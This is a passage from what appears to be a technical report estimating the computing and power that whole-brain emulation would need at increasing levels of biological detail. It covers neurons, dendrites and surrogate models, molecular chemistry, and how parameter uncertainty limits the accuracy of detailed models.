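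This dispute is about single-compartment neurons. Even by Izhikevich's count, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes only 24 times as many operations as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same time step. Level 5 takes a lot of compute mostly because it repeats the calculation in hundreds or thousands of compartments.

*Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) counts the operations in three published models, including their synapses. The simplest has integrate-and-fire neurons, and each incoming spike adds a fixed current. The intermediate model also has point neurons, but the effect of a synapse depends on the receiving neuron's voltage and on how recently the synapse was active. The most detailed model has similar synapses on branching neurons with ion channels. Cremonesi and Schürmann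 assumed that synaptic events arrive at 1 hertz. The last row multiplies their figures by 86 billion neurons.

| | Point neurons, simple synapses | Point neurons, detailed synapses | Branching neurons, detailed synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per simulated second | 2.3 × 10^5 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 8.5 × 10^9 |
| Data moved per neuron per simulated second | 1 megabyte | 130 megabytes | 31 gigabytes |
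| Memory per neuron | 270 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes | 2.9 megabytes |
| Operations per simulated second for a human brain | 2 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 7.3 × 10^20 |

The simplest model takes close to the 10^16 operations that the time-driven formula gives for a human-sized network. The intermediate model takes 74 times as many, and adding branches and ion channels multiplies that by a further 500. The intermediate model needs the least memory because it lumps many synapses together.

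Event-driven programs save much less computation at level 5. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that the speed of the branching model hardly depends on the firing rate, because its ion channels and compartments need updating whether or not the cell fires.

The branching model performs about 0.27 operations for every byte it moves. If all its data came from main memory at every step, a human-sized version would move 2.7 × 10^21 bytes per simulated second. Reading that much from LineShine's fast memory would take about four hours, while the arithmetic would take under five minutes at the machine's peak speed. Storing the model would take 250 petabytes, 46 times the fast memory of El Capitan.

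Good programs reduce this traffic by advancing one neuron through several time steps before moving to the next, which keeps its data in the processor's small, fast cache. This works because a spike takes time to reach other cells, so neurons can't affect each other during those steps. Even with this method, Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that an 18-core processor can run only about four branching neurons in real time, compared with about 50,000 of the simplest kind.

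The simplest network can run about 10,000 times faster than the branching one when few processors share the work, but only about 100 times faster on large clusters. The simplest network requires so little arithmetic that its processors spend most of their time on large clusters waiting for messages.

### What a human brain would take

Izhikevich estimates that one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes 1.2 million operations per simulated second. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had five compartments, the neurons alone would take 5.2 × 10^17 operations per simulated second. Five compartments are enough to separate the cell body from a few main dendrites, but not to give each small branch its own voltage.

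With 10,000 compartments per neuron, about one per synapse under the roadmap's assumptions, the total would be 10^21. That is an overestimate, because most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells with a few short dendrites. If the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex had 10,000 compartments each and the other 70 billion had five, the total would be 1.9 × 10^20, nearly all of it for the cortex. These figures leave out the synapses.

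### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented one of the largest and most detailed level 5 simulations so far. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations Is Changing How We Study the Brain* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with 86 connected regions, 26 billion synapses and about 9 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments. The 2006 Blue Gene simulation had 22 million neurons but only six compartments in each. The team ran the mouse model on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Japan, using data on cell types and connections from the Allen Institute in Seattle.

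Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that the full-scale run was 32 times slower than real time, and that simulations this detailed are commonly thousands of times slower. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s on 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. If both figures describe the same run, simulating one second of mouse cortex activity took 7.31 × 10^15 × 32 = 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. That is about three times as many as Cremonesi and Schürmann's branching neuron needs.

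The result is surprisingly high, at 70 times what Izhikevich's count would predict for the neurons. With 300 compartments per neuron, that count gives about 3 × 10^15 operations. Updating 26 billion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, at ten operations each, would only double this estimate. Shorter time steps and arithmetic on padding data could account for some of the difference. Scaling the run up to a human brain therefore also scales up any inefficiency in the program.

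Scaling by neurons, from 9 million to the human brain's 86 billion, multiplies the computation by about 9,600 and gives 2.2 × 10^21 operations per simulated second. This assumes that the average human neuron takes as much computation as a mouse cortical neuron. That estimate is too high for the cerebellum and probably too low for the human cortex, where neurons are larger and have more synapses. Scaling instead by synapses, of which the human brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, gives 1.6 to 2.9 × 10^21 operations per simulated second.

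| Basis of the estimate | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|
| 5 compartments in every neuron, no synapses | 5 × 10^17 |
| 10,000 compartments in cortical neurons, 5 in the others, no synapses | 2 × 10^20 |
| Cremonesi and Schürmann's branching neuron | 7 × 10^20 |
| 10,000 compartments in every neuron, no synapses | 10^21 |
| Fugaku run, scaled by neurons | 2 × 10^21 |

The estimates that include full dendrites lie within about a factor of ten of each other. They agree better with 10^21, the lower reading of Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 figure, than with the published 10^22.

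If the slowdown grew in proportion to the number of neurons, Fugaku would take about three and a half days to simulate one second of human brain activity, even if the model fitted in its memory. LineShine would take about 25 hours at the speed it sustained in the CerebroSim run. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. By the same scaling, each simulated second would take about six hours.

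Adjusted for machine speed, Lu's human-sized simulation of point neurons processed roughly 10,000 times as many neurons in the same time as the Fugaku run. The operation counts alone suggest a gap of about 100,000 times. The gap in running time is smaller because Lu's chips spent more of their time waiting, as expected from Cremonesi and Schürmann's analysis.

By July 2026, Neulite, the simulator used for the Fugaku run, had a version for GPUs. In a simulation of 8,192 neurons on a desktop computer, it ran 16 times faster than the CPU version.

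The dendrites in the Fugaku model also lack much of the activity of real dendrites and mostly conduct voltage passively towards the cell body. The model uses "perisomatic" neurons, according to Neulite's *Publication* page. These have their main ion channels only around the cell body and a simplified axon in place of the real one, according to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*. Neulite also chooses each synapse's position on the receiving cell at random, subject to general rules, and accepts only a constant current as external input.

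The simulated cortex was therefore not responding to anything, and the Allen Institute's version of the announcement describes its activity as a resting state. The model lacks learning, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov cautions that a model can run on a supercomputer without being complete or accurate. The run shows that a mouse cortex can be simulated at level 5, but it doesn't test whether level 5 predicts anything that level 4 misses.

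### Predicting the spikes of a single cell

Researchers have tested the accuracy of neuron models most thoroughly on single cells in a dish. An experimenter injects a fluctuating current into the cell body and records the spikes. Modellers fit a model to part of the recording, then use it to predict the spikes for a current they did not use in fitting. A real neuron doesn't respond identically to the same current each time, and this variation limits how accurately any model can predict its spikes.

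Simple models do well on this test. Renaud Jolivet and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting spike timing of neocortical pyramidal neurons by simple threshold models*, recorded 24 large pyramidal cells from rat cortex. Their model smooths the input current and fires when the result reaches a threshold that shifts with the cell's recent spikes. When the input fluctuated strongly, the model predicted up to 75% of the spikes to within two milliseconds.

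Public competitions followed, in which teams predicted spikes in recordings the organisers had withheld. Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud reviewed the results in *How Good Are Neuron Models?* (2009). Simple models with a threshold that rises after each spike and then falls were among the best entries. For this task, an integrate-and-fire neuron with adaptation achieves most of the available accuracy. By Izhikevich's count, it needs about 10 operations per simulated millisecond, compared with 1,200 for a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment.

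The Allen Institute later built models of both kinds from its own recordings of mouse neurons. In *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* (2018), Corinne Teeter and colleagues fitted point-neuron models of increasing complexity to 645 cells. The more complex models, with features such as adapting thresholds, better predicted responses to new stimuli. These features add only a few variables per cell and require no dendrites or explicit ion channels.

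Nathan Gouwens and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, built branching models of 170 cells from the same database. Each model used the cell's reconstructed shape, and a search algorithm adjusted the density of ion channels near the cell body to match general features of the recordings, such as firing rate and spike shape. The algorithm did not fit the time of each spike, so comparing the two sets of models on spike timing would favour the point neurons.

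In all these tests, the current enters at the cell body. In a living brain, most input arrives at synapses spread over the dendrites, where nearby synapses can strengthen or weaken each other's effects before their signals reach the cell body. These tests therefore cannot show what a model loses by leaving out the dendrites.

There is good evidence that dendrites do more than carry signals. Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from tissue that surgeons had removed from patients and found spikes in the dendrites that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and became smaller as the input grew. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, which a standard point neuron cannot do. Because the experiment used artificial stimulation, it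 doesn't show how often dendrites do this in a working brain.

*NeuroGPU*, which describes software for running detailed neurons on graphics chips, argues that accurately predicting the voltage in a specific neuron requires detailed simulation. It also reports that fitting such models often takes orders of magnitude more computing for marginal improvements. Both can be true if voltages throughout the cell depend on the details but the timing of its spikes mostly doesn't. Other neurons receive the spikes, so an emulator that predicts the spikes may not need the voltages.

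### The same circuit with and without dendrites

In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2020), Yazan Billeh and colleagues compared levels 4 and 5 in a network of about 230,000 neurons. They built two versions with identical connections, one with point neurons and the other with branching neurons in its central part. They gave both versions visual input and compared the activity with recordings from mice.

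The two versions reproduced the distribution of firing rates about equally well. For these questions, the branching neurons required far more computation for little or no gain in accuracy. This is the most direct evidence available on whether level 5 is worth the extra computation, and it favours level 4.

The comparison is still a weak test of dendrites. A model can match the distribution of firing rates across neurons while being wrong about individual neurons. Billeh and colleagues also tuned the networks to match recordings, and adjusting the strengths of the connections can compensate for missing dendrites. The branching neurons, like those in the Fugaku run, had their active ion channels near the cell body, so we can learn little from the result about dendrites that produce their own spikes.

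Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a central, unresolved question which biological details an emulation needs. They recommend answering it in worms, fish and flies by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals. A comparison like Billeh's would be more informative if modellers could set the connections from such data, because they could not compensate for a missing mechanism by adjusting synaptic strengths.

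### Copying a detailed neuron with a cheaper one

Even if dendrites matter, an emulator may not have to simulate their compartments. It could use a surrogate model that produces the same spikes from the same synaptic input. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They ran a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from rat cortex with many random input patterns, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output in each millisecond.

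An accurate copy of the detailed model required a network five to eight layers deep. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, synaptic channels that open fully only when transmitter is present and the local voltage is already high. They can make the effect of several synapses on the same branch much larger when the synapses are active together. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

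This result did not reduce the arithmetic needed to simulate a neuron, although news reports often treated it as a measure of how complex a neuron is. The large version of the network had about ten million adjustable numbers. If each one is used in one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond, a single neuron takes 2 × 10^10 operations per simulated second, which is more than Cremonesi and Schürmann's count for the average branching neuron. At that rate, a human brain takes 1.7 × 10^21 operations per simulated second.

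Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller surrogate, which they call the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron. Much like a real neuron, it combines its synaptic inputs nonlinearly and stores the results in memory variables that fade at different rates. Beniaguev's network had to process a long stretch of recent input for each prediction. The new model matched the same detailed neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, about a thousandth as many as Beniaguev's network used.

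By the same rough count, this surrogate takes 2 × 10^7 operations per simulated second for one neuron and 1.7 × 10^18 for a human brain. The whole-brain figure is close to the 1.5 × 10^18 for Cremonesi and Schürmann's intermediate model, whose point neurons are simplified copies of the branching neurons in their detailed model.

| How the emulator handles a neuron | Operations per simulated second for a human brain |
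|---|---|
| Point neurons with simple synapses | 2 × 10^16 |
| Point neurons fitted to branching ones | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neurons | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Branching neurons | 7 × 10^20 |
| Deep network for each neuron | 1.7 × 10^21 |

The size of Beniaguev's network therefore reflects the kind of network he used more than the neuron itself. A successful surrogate only puts an upper limit on how much computation a neuron's behaviour requires. Spieler and colleagues lowered that limit by a factor of about a thousand, and it may be lowered again. The neurons in the Fugaku run should be especially easy to compress, because their dendrites are mostly passive and their simple synapses lack the voltage dependence of NMDA receptors.

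It is less clear that surrogates would work in an emulation. Both groups copied a detailed model, including any mistakes in it. Their surrogates matched a single cell under random input, but in a network each neuron's small errors would feed into thousands of others. The detailed model's synapses also had fixed strengths, so the surrogates didn't have to reproduce learning, which in real neurons may depend on the voltage in each branch.

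To emulate a particular person, each neuron would need its own surrogate, because no two neurons have the same shape or arrangement of synapses. Training the surrogates on detailed simulations of all 86 billion neurons would take an enormous amount of computation, though only once. The alternative is a rule that converts a scan of a neuron directly into its surrogate's settings. Storing the settings would be feasible, since 10,000 numbers per neuron, at two bytes each, come to about 1.7 petabytes, roughly the same as storing every synapse.

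## What would it cost to include metabolites, proteins and single molecules?

Levels 6 to 10 add chemistry to the electrical model of level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that these levels need 10^25 to 10^43 operations per second. On today's chips, even a level 6 brain running in real time would use more electricity than the world generates. These estimates assume that the program updates every substance at least 10,000 times per simulated second, but many of the chemical processes that could affect behaviour take seconds or longer. A program that updated those processes only as often as they change could include them with at most about as much computation as the ion channels need.

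### From concentrations to atoms

Levels 6 and 7 represent chemistry as concentrations, first of metabolites (small molecules that cells make and use, such as glucose) and then of proteins. Modellers usually calculate how these change with the law of mass action, under which a reaction's speed is proportional to the concentrations of the substances that react. If substances A and B combine to form C, and C can split up again, the concentration c of C follows

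dc/dt = k₁ab − k₂c

where a and b are the concentrations of A and B, and k₁ and k₂ are rate constants that have to come from experiments. The program adds up such terms for every substance in every compartment, then takes a small step forward in time. The equation assumes that molecules move freely and meet at random. Inside a cell, membranes and other molecules get in the way, so modellers sometimes have to adjust the rates.

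Level 8 also tracks the state of each protein. Many proteins switch on or off when an enzyme attaches a phosphate group to them. A protein with ten places for a phosphate has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, while the roadmap allows for ten states. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that if very many of these combinations matter, the program might have to track each protein molecule individually.

Concentrations stop making sense when there are only a few molecules. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on a dendrite with a volume of around 10^-16 litres. At a concentration of 0.1 micromoles per litre, a spine holds about six molecules of a substance. Instead of using concentrations, a program can track the number of molecules, calculate how likely each reaction is, and randomly choose which one happens next and when. This randomness can change the outcome. In simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom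 cite, some sets of reactions that work as a switch with two stable states in larger volumes lose that stability below 10^-15 litres.

The most complete models of this kind describe JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with only 493 genes (*What it takes to solve the Origin(s) of Life*, 2023). *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (Mathur, Miranda and Nunes-Alves, 2026) describes a version that combines random reactions, diffusion and ordinary rate equations to simulate the whole cell cycle. Even in this cell, some proteins have unknown functions or speeds, according to *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024). Modellers inferred missing values from related cells. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a level 7 brain model would lack most of its rate constants even if a computer could run it.

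Level 9 adds the positions of proteins and larger structures. The largest recent simulations that Mathur and colleagues list contained up to 12,981 proteins and covered 200 microseconds in 20-nanosecond steps. To reach this scale, the modellers treated proteins as rigid and left out the water. The roadmap assumes one-microsecond steps at this level. With 20-nanosecond steps, its estimate would rise from 10^30 to 5 × 10^31 operations per second.

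The main method at level 10 is molecular dynamics, which calculates the force on each atom from the atoms around it, moves every atom slightly, and repeats. The forces come from a force field, a set of formulas or tables that *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) describes as derived from quantum chemistry calculations. Bonded atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only one or two femtoseconds. Simulating one second therefore takes about 10^15 steps.

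### How far one neuron is from reach

*Scaling a Universal Graph Neural Network Force Field to Billions of Atoms* (Lee and Choudhary, 2026) lists the largest molecular dynamics runs with machine-learned force fields, which are fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations. The biggest had 1.62 trillion copper atoms and used 45,000 accelerator chips. Biological runs are much smaller. One on the list, of the protein shell of an HIV particle in water, had 44 million atoms. Researchers can only simulate long periods for tiny systems. Mathur and colleagues describe simulations of 10 to 14 large molecules from inside a human cell that covered 35 microseconds and were run partly on Anton 2, a machine built for such simulations.

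*Computational challenges of tumor spheroid modeling* (2010) calculates that a cell with a radius of 5 micrometres contains 10^13 to 10^14 atoms. A cell of that size is about as big as a small neuron's cell body and has only 6 to 60 times as many atoms as the copper run, so the number of atoms is not the main problem.

The main problem is the number of steps. Lee and Choudhary's speed comparison implies that the copper machine could advance about 2 trillion atoms by one step each second. At that rate, a cell of 5 × 10^13 atoms would take 25 seconds per step, and one simulated second would take about 800 million years. A one-millisecond spike would take 800,000 years. These estimates are optimistic, because the copper force field doesn't include the long-range electrical forces between water, ions and proteins, and because a neuron's branches and its share of the surrounding tissue bring the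 total to more than 10^15 atoms.

Adding chips would speed up the simulation only up to a point, because each step depends on the one before and the chips have to exchange data between steps. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports that a leading molecular dynamics program reaches about 1,000 steps per second on the largest supercomputers, whatever the size of the simulated system, if enough of the machine is available. At that speed, with one femtosecond per step, simulating one second would take about 32,000 years.

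The roadmap's 10^43 may also be too low if the forces have to be accurate. A simulation of carbon on the supercomputer Summit sustained 50 petaFLOP/s, according to *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026). Together with Lee and Choudhary's speed for the same force field, this implies about 2 million operations per atom per step, compared with the roadmap's 1,000 per molecule. For the brain's 10^26 atoms, the total would be 2 × 10^47 operations per simulated second. Most protein simulations use simpler force fields that need far fewer operations, but the choice of force field can affect the results. In one of the simulations of the inside of a human cell, it changed which enzymes touched each other.

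### From operations to watts

The table shows how much power each level would need to run in real time at Landauer's limit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, if every operation erased exactly one bit. It also shows the power each level would need on Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that performs up to 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second on about 1,000 watts.

| Level | Operations per second | Power at Landauer's limit | Power with B200 chips at peak speed |
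|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Metabolome | 10^25 | 29 kilowatts | 4.4 terawatts |
| 7 Proteome | 10^26 | 290 kilowatts | 44 terawatts |
| 8 Protein complexes | 10^27 | 2.9 megawatts | 440 terawatts |
| 9 Distribution of complexes | 10^30 | 2.9 gigawatts | 4.4 × 10^17 watts |
| 10 Single molecules | 10^43 | 2.9 × 10^22 watts | 4.4 × 10^30 watts |

With these chips, level 6 would need more electricity than the world generates, which averages about 3.5 terawatts. At LineShine's Linpack efficiency, it would need 190 terawatts. Level 9 with B200 chips would use more than twice the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Even the theoretical minimum power for level 10 is about 1/13,000 of the Sun's total output.

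A slower simulation needs less power, but it uses the same energy per simulated second. On B200 chips running at peak speed, simulating one second of a level 6 brain would use about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, or $60,000 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

One erased bit per operation is a generous assumption. Figures in Carlsmith imply that current multiplier circuits erase about 700 bits per operation, which would raise the minimum power to 20 megawatts for level 6 and 2 terawatts for level 9.

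However, Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, which a reversible computer can avoid by calculating a result, copying it, and then running the calculation backwards to clear its memory. Carlsmith reports that such a machine could in principle perform very complicated computations with few erasures and a manageable number of extra steps, though some researchers dispute this. Molecular dynamics would suit it well, because Newton's laws also work backwards in time. But nobody has built a reversible computer that could run a brain model, and a real one would still lose some energy to friction-like effects, especially at high speed.

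### Why the chemistry might matter

Thagard's *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) argues that models of the mind should include chemistry. A protein's shape and function can change when another molecule binds to it, so chains of proteins inside a cell can process information. Hormones and similar chemicals also change how whole networks of neurons respond, and Thagard connects this effect with emotion.

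Thagard bases his estimate of 10^23 operations per second on the computation inside cells, which is the weaker part of his case. A neuron's proteins may together determine only a few things that other cells can detect, such as how easily the neuron fires and how strong its synapses are. If so, a model that got those right could ignore the individual proteins. The chemicals that pass between cells are better evidence for his case, because they change behaviour in ways that a wiring diagram doesn't show.

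For example, a circuit of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Neuromodulators change how its cells fire and how strongly they affect each other, so the same wiring can produce different rhythms. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biophysical mechanisms also help it make smooth transitions between rhythms, which most computer models fail to reproduce.

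Sandberg and Bostrom count about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators in the human brain, and expect researchers to find perhaps 50 more. They think an emulation would very likely need even the undiscovered ones.

Gene expression, the process by which cells make proteins from their genes, matters most for predictions over long periods, because lasting changes in synapses depend on it. In many animal experiments, drugs that block the production of new proteins prevent long-term memory but leave short-term memory intact. A model without any counterpart to this process might correctly predict what someone does in the next minute but be wrong about what they will remember next week. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is unknown whether a model could reproduce every form of learning without simulating the network of genes.

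There is also direct evidence that glia affect behaviour. Carlsmith cites a 2019 experiment by Mu and colleagues on astrocytes, a type of glial cell, in zebrafish larvae. When a larva repeatedly tries to swim but doesn't move forward, a signal of these failures builds up in its astrocytes and eventually makes it stop trying. A model of the neurons alone could wrongly predict that the larva would continue.

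Level 11 adds quantum interactions. Ordinary chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, but force fields approximate those effects well enough for many purposes. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum states in larger structures, such as microtubules, also play a part in thought. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a case in which each of the brain's 10^16 microtubules holds one quantum bit and all are linked. An ordinary computer would then have to track about 2^(10^16) numbers, so the emulation would need a quantum computer.

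The main objection is that the brain is too warm and crowded for such quantum states to last. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence, the loss of these states through contact with their surroundings, would take 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds. Neurons operate over about 10^-3 seconds, at least ten billion times longer. Supporters reply that something in the cell may protect the states. Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry, and no brain function that only such effects could explain.

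### Replacing the chemistry with a few slow variables

About 200 chemical species take part in changing synaptic strength, but Sandberg and Bostrom cite work suggesting that many of them do the same few jobs in parallel: starting a change, selecting which patterns of activity cause it, putting it into effect and maintaining it. They think models with a handful of variables per synapse probably cover most of what experimenters observe.

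Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model of this kind in 2016. It works like a row of connected beakers. The liquid level in the first beaker, u₁, is the synapse's current strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Liquid then flows slowly between neighbouring beakers according to

C_k du_k/dt = g_(k−1)(u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k(u_(k+1) − u_k)

where C_k is the width of beaker k and g_k is the width of the tube to the next one. Beakers further along the row are wider and have narrower tubes, so their levels change more slowly. The synapse can therefore learn quickly from new events without losing old memories. Carlsmith notes that when another group added 30 variables of this kind to each synapse in an artificial network, it took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

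The stomach circuit provides similar evidence about whole networks. In a study that Carlsmith cites, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm. A model may therefore reproduce the rhythm without getting every molecular detail right, though versions that match under normal conditions could respond differently to a neuromodulator.

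Slow chemistry also needs fewer updates. Sandberg and Bostrom write that most of the body's metabolites take at least seconds to change, yet their level 6 estimate assumes 10,000 updates per second for every metabolite. A program that kept the roadmap's 10^16 compartments, 100 metabolites per compartment and 1,000 operations per update, but updated each concentration only once per second, would need 10^21 operations per second instead of 10^25.

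| Updates per simulated second | Operations per simulated second | Power with B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^25 | 4.4 terawatts |
| 1 | 10^21 | 440 megawatts |

The slower schedule reduces the compute needed for metabolites to about that of the ion channels. Some substances do change quickly, most importantly calcium, which can rise and fall within milliseconds at a synapse. But level 5 already includes ion concentrations, so its estimate covers calcium.

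The program could probably also use fewer compartments. A small molecule typically drifts tens of micrometres in a second, so a concentration that changes only over seconds will often be similar in neighbouring parts of a cell. With 100 chemical compartments per neuron, simulating the metabolites would take only about 10^18 operations per simulated second. Such large compartments would not work for substances that stay in one place, such as proteins anchored at a particular synapse.

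Similar rough estimates are possible for the other processes that might matter.

| Process | Assumptions | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators | 250 substances, tracked in cubes 10 micrometres wide; 100 updates per second, 20 operations each | 7 × 10^17 |
| Glia | One glial cell per neuron, 100 compartments each; 10 updates per second, 1,000 operations each | 9 × 10^16 |
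| Gene expression | 20,000 genes in every neuron; one update per minute, 1,000 operations each | 3 × 10^16 |
| Slow changes in synapses | 10^14 synapses with 10 variables each; one update per second, 10 operations each | 10^16 |

Together these come to less than 10^18 operations per simulated second, about a thousandth of what level 5 needs. The neuromodulator estimate uses 1.4 × 10^12 cubes, which is the brain's volume divided by the volume of one cube. (Sandberg and Bostrom mistakenly give 1.4 × 10^18 in one passage but use the right number elsewhere.) The estimate assumes 100 updates per second because dopamine from a single release falls by half in about a tenth of a second. Many neuropeptides last for minutes and could be updated far less often.

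These totals depend on the right simplified rules, most of which are not yet known. To find them, researchers might have to run detailed simulations of single synapses or small pieces of tissue. That would take much less computation than simulating a whole brain in the same detail.

### Does molecular detail improve predictions?

There is very little evidence that emulating a brain requires this level of detail. The best evidence comes from cases where simpler models fail. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues was wrong about a cell type that appears to signal with neuropeptides, and wiring-based models of the worm miss signals that travel outside synapses. These failures show that some chemical signals matter, but adding a few variables to the models might be enough to correct them. The zebrafish result also fits a simple model, in which one quantity rises slowly and the larva gives up when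 that quantity gets high enough.

Medical cases suggest that a person's memories and character don't depend on the exact chemical state of the brain at any moment. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped for a time. Their metabolite concentrations must have changed enormously, yet Sandberg and Bostrom note that function and personal identity can return. These cases are less relevant to short-term predictions, since someone's current hunger, fear or drowsiness does depend on brain chemistry.

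A direct test would compare how well two models of the same animal, one with the added chemistry and one without, predict its behaviour. Billeh and colleagues compared levels 4 and 5 in this way for neural activity in the mouse, but nobody seems to have done so for level 6 or beyond. The data needed for such a test are also scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave out neuromodulation, that researchers can track neuromodulators and neuropeptides in only a small part of the brain at once, and that most connectomes don't show which molecules are where.

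## When does more detail stop improving predictions?

Even with unlimited computing power, a more detailed brain model may predict no better than a simple one, and sometimes worse. This happens when nobody has measured the extra quantities the model needs, when small errors grow until they make the forecast unreliable, or when the behaviour being predicted is partly random. Better instruments could supply the missing measurements, but they would only slightly delay the growth of errors and would leave most of the randomness.

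### More numbers to set

Statisticians split the average squared error of a fitted model on new data into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a model makes because it has the wrong form, such as lacking dendrites. Variance is the error from fitting the model to a limited dataset, since a different dataset would have given different parameter values. Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Extra detail usually lowers bias and raises variance.

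The simplest case is a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights chosen to minimise the squared error. Its variance is about σ²p/n, where p is the number of weights, n is the number of independent data points and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose σ² is 1, a simple model has 10 weights and a squared bias of 0.2, and a detailed model has 500 weights and no bias. The table shows how much error each model adds on top of the noise.

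| Data points | Simple model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With fewer than about 2,450 data points, the simple model predicts better, even though the detailed model has the right form. The formula is only a rough guide for brain models because they are not weighted sums. Large artificial networks often predict well even with more adjustable numbers than data points.

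This kind of variance comes only from parameters that modellers have to fit. The fly model that predicted responses to taste and touch had just one free parameter, so it largely avoided the problem. Adding directly measured detail is therefore much less likely to worsen predictions than adding detail that has to be inferred.

A connectome leaves many quantities unmeasured. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitters a neuron uses, which receptors its synapses have, how its ion channels are distributed, or which proteins mark its cell type. These properties help determine how strong each synapse is and how easily each neuron fires. A connectome also can't show how much of each neuromodulator was present at a given moment.

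At level 5, a model needs the density of each type of ion channel in each compartment. With the roadmap's 10^15 compartments and ten channel types, that comes to 10^16 densities. Recording a million neurons ten times per second would take more than 30 years to produce that many data points, even if every data point were independent.

Modellers usually lower the variance by giving all cells of the same type the same properties, as Lappalainen and colleagues did. This adds bias because it removes differences between individual cells, which may be part of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

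### Different circuits with the same activity

Longer recordings don't always help, because very different parameters can produce the same activity, as in the model of the lobster's stomach circuit. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) gave each of the model's seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from zero to the strongest that would make a practical difference, and used five or six versions of each of its three cells. They then simulated every combination and compared the rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters.

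| Requirement | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 |
| Cells fire in the right order | 4,047,375 |
| All 15 measured features of the rhythm fall within the lobsters' range | 452,516 |
| All 15 features lie within 10% of one chosen circuit's | 207 to 633, depending on the circuit |

The 452,516 circuits with a realistic rhythm included every tested strength for six of the seven synapses. Identifying one circuit among 20 million takes about 24 bits of information, but knowing that it matches all 15 features provides only 5.5 bits.

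Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. But even if all lobsters had identical circuits, modellers would still have a problem, because a recording of the rhythm would fit hundreds of thousands of models. More recent work also finds that very different models can behave alike. In one set of similar-behaving model circuits in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

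Any circuit model that fits a rhythm will keep predicting it as long as conditions stay the same. The models may differ only in how they respond to a change, such as a drug or an injury, so measuring those responses is a way to find the right parameters. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a network of oscillating cells can shift their timing and so reveal the strength of individual connections. Experimenters can therefore rule out many more models by disturbing a brain in many ways than by only watching it.

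A connectome omits the conductances of each cell's ion channels, which may also be the numbers that matter most. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that, in models of the lobster circuit, the rhythm withstands changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels.

Detailed models of single neurons have had similar trouble in new conditions. Almog and Korngreen (2016) ran three simple computational tests on three publicly available models of the large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex. From the results and a partial survey of other models, they concluded that current compartment models work poorly outside the specific problems they were built for. Better data could change that, but for now realistic dendrites and channels don't guarantee that a model will work in unfamiliar situations.

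### How fast small errors grow

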